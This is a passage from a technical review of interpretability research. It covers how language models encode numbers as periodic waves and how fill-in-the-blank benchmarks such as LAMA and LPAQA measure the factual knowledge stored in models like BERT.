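The pairs for periods 2 and 5 determine the last digit of 37, because 7 is the only odd digit that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The period-10 pair encodes the same digit again. These three pairs can't distinguish 37 from 7 or 97, but the period-100 pair can. It can be imprecise and still identify 37 exactly, because the nearest remaining candidates, 27 and 47, are 36° away.

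A linear probe given these eight cosines and sines, without noise, for every integer from 0 to 99 can predict the value with an RMSE of about 18 at best, compared with 29 for always guessing the mean. With only periods 2, 5 and 10, it barely improves on guessing the mean, although those pairs identify the last digit perfectly. The error is large because the cosines and sines repeat while the value keeps rising. On the period-100 circle, for example, 0 and 99 are neighbours, so any weighted sum of that circle's cosine and sine is almost the same for both. Real hidden states also contain the straight part of the helix, which would explain why linear probes recover a number's approximate size.

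A better method is to compare the vector with the wave code of every candidate number and choose the closest match. Multiplying the two codes entry by entry and adding the products gives candidate m the score

score(m) = Σ cos(2π(37 − m)/T), summed over T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The correct answer, 37, scores 4. The next-highest scores are 3.81, for both 27 and 47, while 36 and 38 score only 1.12. A noisy reading would therefore be more likely to turn 37 into 47 than into 38, which resembles the errors Levy and Geva saw on addition problems.

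### Four probes on the same embeddings

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, compared four probes on the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999:

| Probe | Formula |
|---|---|
| Linear | value = a · x + b |
| Logarithmic | value = exp(a · x + b) − 1 |
| Binary | score of n = (W_out b_n) · (W_in x) |
| Sinusoidal | score of n = (W_out s_n) · (W_in x) |

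In these formulas, x is the embedding. The list b_n contains the binary digits of n (100101 for 37), and s_n contains sines and cosines of n with many periods. The matrix W_in reduces the embedding to 100 numbers, and W_out converts each candidate's code to 100 numbers as well. The linear and logarithmic probes round their output to the nearest integer, while the other two choose the candidate with the highest score.

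An ordinary classifier, with separate weights for every number, would not work here. A model has only one embedding for "42", so if 42 is in the test set, the classifier has no example of it to learn from. The sinusoidal probe can still identify 42, because the formula gives its code, s_42, and the probe learns how embeddings relate to codes from the training numbers.

Kadlčík and colleagues tested models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They divided the numbers into 20 parts and tested each part with a probe trained on other parts. The sinusoidal probe did best, with an accuracy they describe as near-perfect for almost every model. For Llama 3 1B, it failed on only four numbers (0, 4, 977 and 999), an accuracy of 99.6%. Accuracy is a far stricter measure than RMSE, since an answer of 376 for 375 counts as wrong.

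The same probes scored zero on random vectors and on embeddings shuffled among the numbers. The sine waves in the formula therefore cannot produce the result unless the embeddings have a matching order.

OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings showed little sign of wave patterns and the sinusoidal probe did poorly, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. It presumably stores numbers in a form that this probe cannot decode. A probe that works on a dozen models can therefore give a misleadingly low score on another.

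### Ordinary sentences, layer by layer

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) went beyond input embeddings and followed numbers through every layer of six models from the same three families. They used about 700,000 pieces of text, including recipes, legal documents with dates, word problems and medical codes. Their new probe learns the frequency, height and starting point of each wave from the data. As before, the test numbers did not occur in the training set.

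The sinusoidal probes got more than 80% of the numbers right in all but two cases, and more than 90% in most. The accuracies below 80% came mainly from the first and last layers. According to the researchers' analysis, those layers spread number information over most of the vector's features, where it mixes with information about language, while the middle layers concentrate it in a small set of waves. When a probe was trained on all of a model's layers except a middle one, it was close to 100% accurate on that layer.

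Probes trained on arithmetic prompts did not transfer well to ordinary sentences, but probes trained on sentences worked on both. Earlier results from bare numbers and sums, including those of Zhu and colleagues and of Levy and Geva, may therefore depend on the artificial prompts they used.

Štefánik and colleagues also tried to recover every token of a multi-token number from the hidden state of its last token. In a small Llama 3 model, they recovered the token just before the last one 99% of the time. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back.

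### A visible wave may not separate the remainders

Many claims about waves rest on a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a pattern repeats at each period. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, show that this evidence is weaker than it looks. For the embeddings e(0), …, e(N − 1), they compute

F_ν = (1/√N) Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn),

where ν is the frequency, or 1 divided by the period. The squared length of F_ν is the power at that frequency, and a peak in the power is called a spike. The researchers found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pre-trained model they examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and also in GloVe. They even found them in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. That count involves no model at all.

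Their second test is a linear probe that predicts n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T. Guessing is right more often for small T, so they report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the guessing rate:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

For last digits (T = 10), an accuracy of 10% gives a κ of 0 and an accuracy of 87% gives about 86%.

A theorem in the paper proves that a spike of any size can occur together with a κ near zero. Its proof builds one-dimensional embeddings of the form

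e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · ⌊n/T⌋,

where ⌊n/T⌋ is the whole part of n/T. Take T = 2, A = 1 and the numbers from 0 to 99. If B is 0.01, the even numbers lie between 0 and 0.49 and the odd ones between 1 and 1.49, so a single threshold separates them. If B is 10, the embeddings run 0, 1, 10, 11, 20, 21 and so on, alternating between even and odd, and no threshold gets more than 51 of the 100 numbers right. The power at period 2 is 25 in both cases, because the transform measures the average gap between odd and even numbers, which stays at 1. Changing B only spreads out the numbers within each group.

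The theorem's further claim that no linear probe can beat chance without power at period T or its harmonics is slightly too strong. Zero power means that all remainders have the same average embedding, so logistic regression, the probe used in the paper, cannot beat chance. Other linear rules may still do so. For example, if three even numbers have the embeddings 0, 0 and 3 and three odd numbers all have the embedding 1, both groups average 1, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies five of the six correctly.

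The problem also occurs in practice. Fu and colleagues trained models of up to about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text and probed their number embeddings:

| Model | κ for odd or even, % | κ for last digit, % |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | near 0 | near 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85 | 39 |

The transformer is the design behind BERT and GPT, and Gated DeltaNet is a recent alternative that reads text sequentially. The LSTM's embeddings had more power at period 10 than the transformer's, but they also varied widely among numbers with the same last digit, which kept the probe from detecting the pattern. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, partly fixed this problem.

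The researchers altered the training text to find out what the transformer learns from. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how common each number is, the spikes remained but κ fell to chance. Moving intact sequences of numbers into unrelated text lowered κ for the last digit from 85.4% to 28.8%. When no number could interact with any other, κ was 45.0%. So the model learns last digits partly from the surrounding words and partly from other numbers nearby, while number frequencies alone are enough to produce the spikes.

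In larger pre-trained models, κ for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 was above 98% throughout. For division by 7, it was 84.4% in DeepSeek-V3 but no better than chance in Llama 3 8B. Kadlčík and colleagues could identify the exact numbers in Llama 3 models, and a number determines its remainder, so Llama's embeddings still contain the information needed to find the remainder after division by 7. However, a linear probe cannot compute that remainder from waves with other periods.

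### Evidence that models compute with the waves

To test whether models use the waves, several of these groups also altered hidden states and observed the effect on the answer.

Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversed the two coordinates of one digit's circle. This should move the digit by five, so that 375 becomes 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A comparable intervention along a straight line produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. Zhu and colleagues had reported a success rate of up to 73% for a linear intervention, but they counted any larger answer as a success.

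Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, inserted either the right number's full hidden state or a reconstruction of it, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The full state raised it by 8.34, the nine-part helix by 7.21, the first nine principal components (a general-purpose summary of the same size) by 6.13, and a polynomial fit by 3.09. Removing the helix from the hidden state hurt addition about as much as removing the whole state. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

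Addition on circles means adding angles. For 37 + 25, the period-10 angles are 252° and 180°, which add up to 432°, or 72° after a full turn. This stands for a last digit of 2. The period-100 angles are 133.2° and 90°, and their sum, 223.2°, stands for 62. In GPT-J, attention heads, which move information between tokens, carry the waves of both numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 build the waves of the sum, and later layers turn them into an answer. Zhou and colleagues found a similar split in GPT-2 XL, where slow waves narrow the answer to a range of nearby numbers and fast waves select the right one. Given 15 + 93, for instance, one layer raises the scores of all even numbers.

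Even in GPT-J, the helix does not fully account for how the model represents numbers. It did worse than the general-purpose summary on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so the model may use other structure for these tasks.

Repairing embeddings gives some further support. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the four embeddings in Llama 3 1B that their probe misread to fit the wave pattern. Errors in additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, though with only four tokens this is suggestive at best. Štefánik and colleagues shifted hidden states towards the wave pattern of the correct answer and fixed up to 30% of wrong multiplications and 42% of wrong divisions. Later layers can evidently use such patterns, but the experiment doesn't show how the model would compute the answer, because the researchers supplied it.

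### When a sentence becomes one vector

Search systems often use text-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* tested 13 of them on 1,000 financial questions, such as which stocks have a price-earnings ratio above 200. Each question came with two answers that differed only in the number, for example 220 and 180. A model passed a test if the question's vector was more similar to the right answer's vector than to the wrong answer's. The models passed 54% of the tests on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Those built on large language models averaged 56%, and BERT-like ones averaged 51%.

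Accuracy depended on the format of the number, averaging 62% for numbers such as 0.8 but only 50% for four-digit integers. The models generally did better when asked only which number is above 200. In Qwen3-Embedding-8B, sentences about a shareholding that differed by a single unit had almost identical vectors, which suggests that the vectors mostly encode the topic.

Still, a failed test doesn't prove that the number is lost. Both 220 and 180 are 20 away from 200, so even vectors that preserved all three values exactly would not favour the right answer unless the word "above" shifted the question's vector towards larger numbers. The test also can't show what a trained probe might recover.

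The paper did run such a probe, and concludes that numbers are easier to decode from BERT-like models. It bases this on adjusted R² scores between 1.01 and 4.98. Adjusted R² measures goodness of fit with a correction for the number of inputs, and a valid score cannot exceed 1. The standard formula gives a score above 1 only when the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are test items, and a worse fit then raises the score. These scores therefore don't support the paper's conclusion.

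### BERT and the role of tokenisation

None of these studies applied a sinusoidal probe to BERT, so the low scores from 2019 remain valid measurements, but their interpretation is now much less certain. Wallace and colleagues trained their decoding probes to output a value, which can miss exact information encoded as sinusoids. Their three-layer network could in principle have learned to decode sinusoids, but it had to learn the encoding from a few thousand examples.

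GPT-2 is the closest comparison to BERT. Its smallest version, released in 2019, has 124 million parameters, about as many as the smaller BERT. When Fu and colleagues probed the 819 numbers that have their own token in GPT-2, κ for the last digit was 99.9%. These tokens don't give the model the numbers' digits, so the information must come from training on text. BERT may hold similar information, although it was trained on a different task and different text.

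The results also weaken the case against splitting numbers into tokens. Mistral splits every number into digits, and Levy and Geva decoded its numbers as accurately as Llama 3's. GPT-2, much like BERT, gives some three-digit numbers a single token and splits others. Yet a probe on GPT-2's hidden state at the last token, in a middle layer, recovered the remainder after division by 1,000 with a κ of 98.1%, for numbers up to 999,999. Part of that task is easy, because the last token often contains some or all of the last three digits. But irregular splitting alone evidently doesn't prevent a model from assembling a number.

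Splitting numbers into several tokens can even encourage a model to form waves. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition alone. When the numbers had up to nine digits and each token held three, the models developed clear waves and the probes scored almost perfectly. In 640,700 + 120,500, for example, the last tokens add up to 1,200, so the model has to output 200 and carry 1. Circles are well suited to this kind of addition with remainders. When every number and sum fitted into one token, the task didn't require it, and the probes stayed near chance.

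The periods also depend on the number base. Models trained on addition in base 15 learned to separate remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, while those trained in base 16 showed no usable pattern. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the factors of the base. Ten is 2 × 5 and fifteen is 3 × 5, so finding the last digit splits into two smaller, independent problems. Sixteen doesn't allow this split because its only prime factor is 2.

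## Asking for facts with fill-in-the-blank sentences

A probe trained on the embeddings of some numbers can read the values of others, because all numbers lie on one scale. Birthplaces have no common scale, and knowing that Dante was born in Florence is almost no help in finding out where Chopin was born, so a trained probe has little to generalise from. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) instead tests the language model directly, by having it fill in the blank in a sentence that states the fact.

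They called their test LAMA, short for Language Model Analysis. By their definition, a model knows a fact (subject, relation, object) if it can predict the masked object in cloze sentences that express the fact. The knowledge bases in the paper's title are databases that store facts as these triples. Most of LAMA's facts came from Wikidata, a large public knowledge base that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia.

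### From a triple to a score

One of the paper's examples is the triple (Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, born in, Florence), which gives a Baroque composer's birthplace. The birthplace template turns it into the prompt "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in [MASK]." Petroni and colleagues ranked only the roughly 21,000 tokens shared by all six models in their study. The table shows the five highest-ranked tokens for BERT-large, the 24-layer version of BERT. The percentages were calculated from the paper's logarithms, assuming they are natural logarithms.

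| Rank | Token | Log probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rome | −1.8 | 17% |
| 2 | Florence | −1.8 | 17% |
| 3 | Naples | −1.9 | 15% |
| 4 | Milan | −2.4 | 9% |
| 5 | Bologna | −2.5 | 8% |

Florence ties with Rome to one decimal place, but Rome comes first in the list, so the prediction is a miss under P@1 and a hit under P@10. The five cities are all Italian and together have about 65% of the probability, while a token chosen at random from 21,000 would almost never be an Italian city. BERT evidently has some information about Conti, or at least about people with Italian names, but P@1 does not reflect it.

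Some questions have several right answers. Switzerland borders Germany, France, Italy and Austria, and each of these is a separate fact. Suppose the test is for Austria, and a model ranks Germany first, France second and Austria third. Petroni and colleagues remove every other answer that their data list as valid, so Austria moves up to first place and the model gets full credit. How well this works depends on how complete the data are. For "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with [MASK]", the expected answer was Uganda, but BERT-large ranked India first. Kenya does have diplomatic relations with India, so if the data lack that fact, a true answer counts as an error.

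For one relation, P@k is the share of facts whose correct object is among the k highest-ranked candidates. LAMA averages this share over all relations:

P@k = (1/R) Σ_r (1/n_r) Σ_i [rank of the correct object in fact i ≤ k].

Here R is the number of relations, n_r is the number of facts for relation r, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Every relation has the same weight, however many facts it has.

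### Four sources of facts

Google-RE supplied 5,527 facts about where and when people were born and where they died. Human raters had checked each fact against a passage from Wikipedia. In a sample record on the dataset's Hugging Face page, *LAMA*, five raters confirmed from a sentence about the American politician Peter F. Martin that he was born in 1941. The corresponding template is "[X] (born [Y])."

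T-REx is the largest source, with 34,039 facts from Wikidata covering 41 relations. Petroni and colleagues took at most 1,000 facts per relation and wrote one template for each relation. Two relations are one-to-one, like a country and its capital. Another 23 are many-to-one, such as place of birth, where many people can share a birthplace. The remaining 16 are many-to-many, such as sharing a border.

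A program matched the T-REx facts to Wikipedia sentences. Its developers reported an accuracy of 97.8%, but Kalo and Fichtel (2022), in *KAMEL*, consider the quality rather low and blame the tool that identified the entities. Such errors matter less for the language models than for the system that Petroni and colleagues compared them with, because the models never receive the matched sentences in the main test.

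ConceptNet, a database of common-sense knowledge, supplied 11,458 facts covering 16 relations. For each fact, the researchers found a sentence containing both the subject and the object and masked the object, rather than filling in a template. One such prompt is "Ravens can [MASK]", with "fly" as the answer. Finally, they manually rewrote 305 questions from SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia, as fill-in-the-blank sentences. For example, "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by [MASK]."

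### Three baselines

The simplest baseline ignores the subject and ranks words by how often they are the correct object for the relation in the test data. For example, it gives the same ranking of birthplaces for every person. Because the ranking is based on the test answers, no other model with one fixed ranking per relation could score higher.

The main baseline for Google-RE and T-REx was a relation extractor, a program that takes a sentence and outputs the triples it expresses. Relation extractors were a standard tool for building knowledge bases from text. Petroni and colleagues used an existing LSTM extractor trained on Wikipedia sentences labelled with Wikidata relations. They ran it on sentences known to express the test facts and stored the resulting triples in a small knowledge base. To answer a query, they looked up the subject and ranked the objects stored under the query's relation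 by the extractor's confidence.

The extractor also needs entity linking, which identifies the person or place a name refers to. One version of the baseline matched names letter by letter, and the other used an oracle, a component that supplies the correct links from the test data. Suppose the extractor reads "Dante was born in Florence, a rival of Siena" and wrongly outputs (Florence, born in, Siena). The oracle replaces "Florence" with Dante and "Siena" with Florence, so the answer counts as correct. With the oracle, the extractor only has to detect that the sentence states a birthplace.

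BERT had to answer from its parameters alone, while the extractor had a sentence containing the answer and an oracle to correct its mistakes. The extractor still got only 13.8% of birthplaces right, which suggests that it failed to detect a birthplace in most of the sentences that stated one. BERT was therefore compared with a weak system that had a lot of help.

For SQuAD, the baseline was DrQA, a question-answering system that searches Wikipedia for relevant articles and picks an answer from them. Petroni and colleagues restricted both DrQA and the language models to single-token answers.

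### How BERT did

The table shows P@1 in percent for the baselines and four of the six language models. Transformer-XL is a left-to-right model, and ELMo combines a left-to-right network with a right-to-left one.

| Facts | Most frequent object | Extractor, name matching | Extractor, oracle | Transformer-XL | ELMo 5.5B | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE, birthplace | 4.6 | 3.5 | 13.8 | 2.7 | 7.5 | 14.9 | 16.1 |
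| Google-RE, birth date | 1.9 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Google-RE, place of death | 6.8 | 0.1 | 7.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 13.1 | 14.0 |
| Google-RE, all | 4.4 | 1.2 | 7.6 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| T-REx, one-to-one | 1.8 | 0.6 | 10.0 | 36.5 | 13.1 | 68.0 | 74.5 |
| T-REx, many-to-one | 23.9 | 5.4 | 33.8 | 18.0 | 6.5 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| T-REx, many-to-many | 22.0 | 7.7 | 36.7 | 16.5 | 7.4 | 24.7 | 24.3 |
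| T-REx, all | 22.0 | 6.1 | 33.8 | 18.3 | 7.1 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet | 4.8 | – | – | 5.7 | 6.2 | 15.6 | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | – | – | – | 3.9 | 4.3 | 14.1 | 17.4 |

BERT-large beat the extractor with the oracle on Google-RE, scoring 10.5 against 7.6, and came close to it on T-REx, scoring 32.3 against 33.8. Without the oracle, the extractor scored only 1.2 on Google-RE and 6.1 on T-REx.

BERT-large nearly ties with the extractor on T-REx in large part because of facts about capitals. Zhong and colleagues point out that the one-to-one group contains only two relations, "capital" and its inverse, "capital of". BERT-large got 74.5% of these facts right, and the extractor got 10.0%. Over the other 39 relations, BERT-large averaged about 30% and the extractor about 35%. On many-to-many relations, BERT-large scored 24.3%, barely more than the 22.0% for always choosing the most frequent object.

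That baseline does so well because some relations have one very common answer. According to Zhong and colleagues, the answer is French for 60% of the native-language examples and Antarctica for 72% of the continent examples. BERT-large correctly puts the Bailey Peninsula in Antarctica, but so would a program that always answered "Antarctica". BERT-large also gives Malayalam as the native language of the Indian actor Mammootty, which is better evidence that it knows the fact, although the name may have helped. BERT's ten-point lead over the baseline on T-REx doesn't measure how many facts it knows, since BERT and the baseline may be right about different facts.

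Birth dates are the only numerical relation in the test. BERT-large got 1.4% of them right, about 26 of 1,825. Always guessing the most frequent year would have scored higher. P@1 counts near misses as wrong, so the result doesn't show whether BERT can place people in the right decade.

Words have a similar problem. For "English bulldog is a subclass of [MASK]", BERT-large ranked "dogs" first and the expected answer, "dog", third. For the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes, it gave "Labour" instead of "Labor". The problem is worst for ConceptNet. For "Time is [MASK]", the expected answer was "finite", and BERT-large's first three choices were "short", "passing" and "precious". Its score of 19.2 on ConceptNet surely understates how often its answers were sensible.

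BERT-large answered 17.4% of the 305 SQuAD questions correctly, and DrQA answered 37.5%. At P@10, which counts a question as correct if the answer is among the top ten guesses, the scores were 57.1% and 63.5%, a gap that Petroni and colleagues call remarkably small. (The paper's introduction attributes the 63.5% to a knowledge base, but the results section makes clear that it belongs to DrQA.) However, allowing ten guesses helps a system that knows only what kind of word fits. For example, one prompt has a blank for the colour the organisers used to mark the fiftieth Super Bowl, and ten guesses cover most of the common colours.

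A better reason to look beyond BERT's first choice is that a system built on top of it could use a correct answer ranked third or fourth, just as NAQANet used number information that was only implicit in its word vectors. On T-REx, BERT ranked the correct object in its top ten for about 60% of the facts and in its top hundred for about 80%.

Differences in performance between the language models are hard to attribute to their designs. Transformer-XL was trained on 103 million words and BERT on 3.3 billion. Transformer-XL also can't use the words after a blank. Petroni and colleagues say that they compared existing models as they were and did not test how well each architecture learns from the same text.

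### Facts outside the test

Four design choices determine which facts LAMA can detect.

The researchers wrote one template by hand for each relation, so a fact counts as unknown if a model would give it only in response to a different wording. Some templates are awkward. For the relation between an institution and the territory it governs, the template is "[X] is a legal term in [Y]", which produces "president of the French Republic is a legal term in [MASK]". Petroni and colleagues found both better and worse wordings for some relations, and Zhengbao Jiang and colleagues later searched systematically for better ones.

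Every answer in LAMA is a single token, which excludes New York, Angela Merkel and most villages. Petroni and colleagues chose this rule because predicting longer answers requires further decisions, such as how to compare a two-token answer with a three-token one, and they didn't want those decisions to affect the scores. They dropped two of Google-RE's five relations because the objects mostly had several tokens. Kalo and Fichtel object that the rule makes the test easier. Words that are single tokens in several vocabularies are usually frequent, so LAMA's geographical answers tend to be countries and large, well-known cities.

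LAMA masks only the object of each fact. It can test whether a model predicts where Dante was born, but not how Dante is related to Florence, because a relation usually takes several words and can be phrased in many ways. It can test for a subject only if the data also contain the reverse relation, as they do for capitals.

The models share a vocabulary to make the comparison fair. ELMo's own vocabulary has about 800,000 words and BERT's about 30,000 tokens, so ELMo would otherwise have far more wrong answers available. But sharing a vocabulary also turns the test into a multiple-choice question with 21,000 options. If a model's top answer is outside the list, the researchers use its best answer within the list, so the model may get credit for an answer it would not otherwise have given.

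### The lower-bound argument

Petroni and colleagues argue that because a different template might retrieve more facts, their scores are a lower bound on what a model knows. Suppose one template retrieves 30 out of 100 birthplaces, and another retrieves 25, including 10 that the first one missed. The model then knows at least 40 of them, and a third template could only raise that number. If K is the set of facts the model knows and K_t the set that template t retrieves,

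|K_t| ≤ |K|, provided that every fact in K_t is also in K.

Treating the number of correct answers as a lower bound on what the model knows assumes that a correct answer shows the model holds the fact and that the prompt contributes nothing to the answer. If 15 of the 30 correct birthplaces were lucky guesses, the model might know only 15, and 30 would be too high for a lower bound. Later tests used misleading names and negated prompts to examine how often BERT guesses. A handwritten template contributes nothing to the answer, but one tuned on other birthplaces may, so Zhong and colleagues question whether scores from tuned prompts are lower bounds.

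One reply is that LAMA's definition makes the condition true automatically. If knowing a fact means filling in the blank correctly, a lucky guess counts as knowledge. But then the lower bound is little more than a count of the model's correct answers. Safavi and Koutra see this as a wider problem in the field, where studies set their own standards for what a model should know and so reach different conclusions.

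Petroni and colleagues defend using one template by comparing language models to knowledge bases. A knowledge base that stores a relation as "works-for" returns nothing to a user who asks for "is-working-for", but researchers still measure its accuracy by using the right name. The analogy is imperfect because a knowledge base comes with a list of its relation names, and nobody has such a list for BERT.

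They also ran a small test of how much wording matters. For each of up to 100 facts per relation, they picked ten Wikipedia sentences that expressed the fact, masked the object in each, and compared the ranks each model gave the correct object. These ranks varied least for the two BERT models and ELMo 5.5B, and were usually near the top. Those models were trained on Wikipedia, though, so their training data may have included the same sentences. The original ELMo was not trained on Wikipedia and did almost as well, so memorised sentences are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

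The lower bound applies to the number of facts, not to the percentage. A score of 32.3 doesn't mean that BERT-large stores at least 32.3% of the facts in Wikidata, because LAMA includes only relations and answers that suit the test. Researchers still use the argument within that limit. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) states that a LAMA score can only be a lower bound, and *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) applies the same reasoning to a much larger model, from which it extracts an entire knowledge base.

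### Co-occurrence, frequency and confidence

Petroni and colleagues warn that BERT-large's lead on Google-RE doesn't mean it gets the answers "for the right reasons". Its training data probably included sentences that state these facts, but it may have learned only that certain names and places tend to occur together. In that case, it would answer "Florence" for Dante whether the question was about his birth, his exile or his favourite city.

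In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tested this suspicion on facts from T-REx. They counted how often each subject and object appear in the same sentence in BERT's training text. Safari, for example, occurs with Apple in 269 sentences and with Google in 256. They then compared how often the model predicts the object that appears most often with a subject and how often it predicts the second most frequent one, after adjusting for the rough number of shared sentences. The prompts included ordinary templates, such as "[X] is a product of [Y]", and ones that express a different relation, such as "[X] was sold to [Y]", because a model that ignores the relation should give the same answer to both.

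If an object was the one that appeared most often with the subject, this raised its chance of being BERT-large's answer by 19.8 percentage points. Appearing most often with the prompt's wording, regardless of the subject, raised the chance by 9.3 points. Having the complete sentence in the training text raised it by only 4.1 points. The researchers conclude that BERT relies more on shallow associations than on memorised sentences.

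The size of the first effect is uncertain. A subject's most frequent partner is often also the correct answer, as with Paris and France, so a model that had learned the fact would show some of the same effect. Elazar and colleagues inferred the effects from existing data, which requires assuming that no unmeasured factor influences both the word counts and the predictions. They didn't retrain any model on altered text to check this.

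In the original LAMA study, BERT-large's accuracy on T-REx rose with the number of times a fact's object occurs in the training text, but not with the number of times its subject does. BERT may learn more about common objects, or it may predict common words when its confidence is low, which would often be right for relations where a few answers cover most of the facts.

Later studies found that the frequency of the subject does matter. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), Pythia-12B answered questions correctly more often when the entity was more frequent in its training data. For the same entity, it also did better with names that were more frequent. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references and checked more than 8,900 of them. Recall quality followed an S-shaped curve in a weighted sum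 of the logarithms of the model's parameter count and the topic's frequency in training data. Across 16 models from four families, these two quantities explained 60% of the variance in recall quality. Neither study used LAMA's questions. LAMA's restriction to common single-token answers may partly explain why the subject's frequency seemed not to matter in 2019.

Among the correlations in the LAMA study that bear on practical use, the strongest was between accuracy and confidence. BERT-large was right much more often when it gave its first choice a high probability. It gave "Malayalam" a log probability of −0.2, or about 82%. For "Hamburg Airport is named after [MASK]", its first choice was "Hess", at −7.0, or less than 0.1%, and "Hamburg" came fourth. A user who discarded answers below some threshold would lose few correct ones of this kind. But the threshold would also have accepted "dogs"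 for the bulldog, at −0.3, which is wrong only by the rules of the test.

### What the comparison with knowledge bases means

The claim in the LAMA paper is narrower than its title suggests. BERT-large recalled about as many of the test facts as one relation extractor could obtain from sentences that stated them, with an oracle to link the names. Wikidata was not part of the comparison, and would score 100% on T-REx by construction because the answers come from it. To check whether BERT had an advantage because it had processed more text, Petroni and colleagues gave the extractor another 103 million words, and its performance hardly changed. They suggest that language models trained on ever more text might one day replace knowledge bases that programs extract from text. Such models don't need a fixed list of relations or human annotation.

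In *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021) argue that recalling individual facts is only part of what a knowledge base does. Its users can also list its contents, correct an entry and look up where it came from, whereas a language model only assigns probabilities. GPT-3, a much larger left-to-right model, correctly gave Alan Turing's birthplace as London with 83% confidence. For the computer scientist Yann LeCun's citizenship, it gave France 67% and Canada 26%, although he is a citizen of France and the United States. Wikidata listed only his French citizenship, which was incomplete but correct.

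Razniewski and colleagues also tried questions with no correct answer. Turing never married, and Wikidata explicitly records this, but GPT-3 completed "Alan Turing married" with "Sara Lavington". LAMA can't detect this fault because all its questions have answers. Questions with many correct answers are also a problem. The Turing Award had 73 winners at the time, and finding them all in GPT-3's ranking would have meant going through many wrong names. Razniewski and colleagues recommend using language models to check new entries for a knowledge base rather than to replace it. They concede that models can go beyond existing knowledge bases in some ways. For instance, GPT-3 correctly named several of Turing's colleagues, a relation that the major knowledge bases didn't cover.

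LAMA tests whether a model can supply facts taken from a knowledge base, so, as *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) points out, it can't reveal any knowledge outside the benchmark. In *GPTKB 2.0*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) instead asked a large model for everything it could state about one entity, then about each entity that appeared in the answers, and so on. The result contains 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. They estimate that 36.8% of those entities are missing from Wikidata.

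This approach addresses several of the earlier objections. Users can search, count and correct the triples as they would in any other database. Each entity has a description, which distinguishes the city of Munich from the film *Munich*. However, a fact can be traced only to the prompt that produced it, not to the text from which the model learned it.

Human judges rated 94.5% of 200 triples sampled from GPTKB as true and 2% as false. Even apart from the difference between the models, this figure isn't comparable with BERT-large's 32.3 on T-REx, because GPTKB measures how many of the facts a model generates are true, while LAMA measures how many facts selected by researchers the model can complete. A model that generated only a few facts about famous cities could do very well on the first measure and very badly on the second.

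## How the wording of the question changes the answer

LAMA uses one prompt per relation, so it can miss facts that a model learned from differently worded sentences. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) searched for prompts that retrieve more of the same facts. They automatically generated about 40 prompts for each of the 41 T-REx relations and tested them on training facts that are not in LAMA. They then queried BERT with the best prompt or with several at once, and published the prompts as LPAQA.

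### Finding other wordings

One of their two methods, mining, takes prompts from Wikipedia. The researchers collected sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known fact, assumed that they expressed the relation, and kept the words in between. For example, "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" becomes "[X] was born in [Y]".

This doesn't work for "The capital of France is Paris", where the only word between the two names is "is". For such sentences they used a dependency parser, a program that links each word to the word it grammatically depends on. The shortest chain of links from "France" to "Paris" is

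France – of – capital – is – Paris.

The leftmost word of this chain in the sentence is "capital" and the rightmost is "Paris", so the prompt runs from one to the other: "capital of [X] is [Y]". Jiang and colleagues kept the 40 most frequent prompts for each relation, leaving out any longer than ten words or made up only of punctuation and very common words.

The other method, paraphrasing, starts from an existing prompt. A translation program turns it into seven German versions and each of those into seven English ones, which gives 49 candidates. The researchers ranked these by

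P(German version | original) × P(new English version | German version)

and kept the highest. "[X] shares a border with [Y]" might come back as "[X] adjoins [Y]". Paraphrases mostly keep the meaning of the original, while mined prompts vary more and can drift away from the relation.

### Choosing and combining prompts

The training set has about 950 facts per relation. For a prompt t and n training facts, each with a subject x and a correct object y, the accuracy of the prompt is

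A(t) = (1/n) Σ [BERT's first choice for x with prompt t is y],

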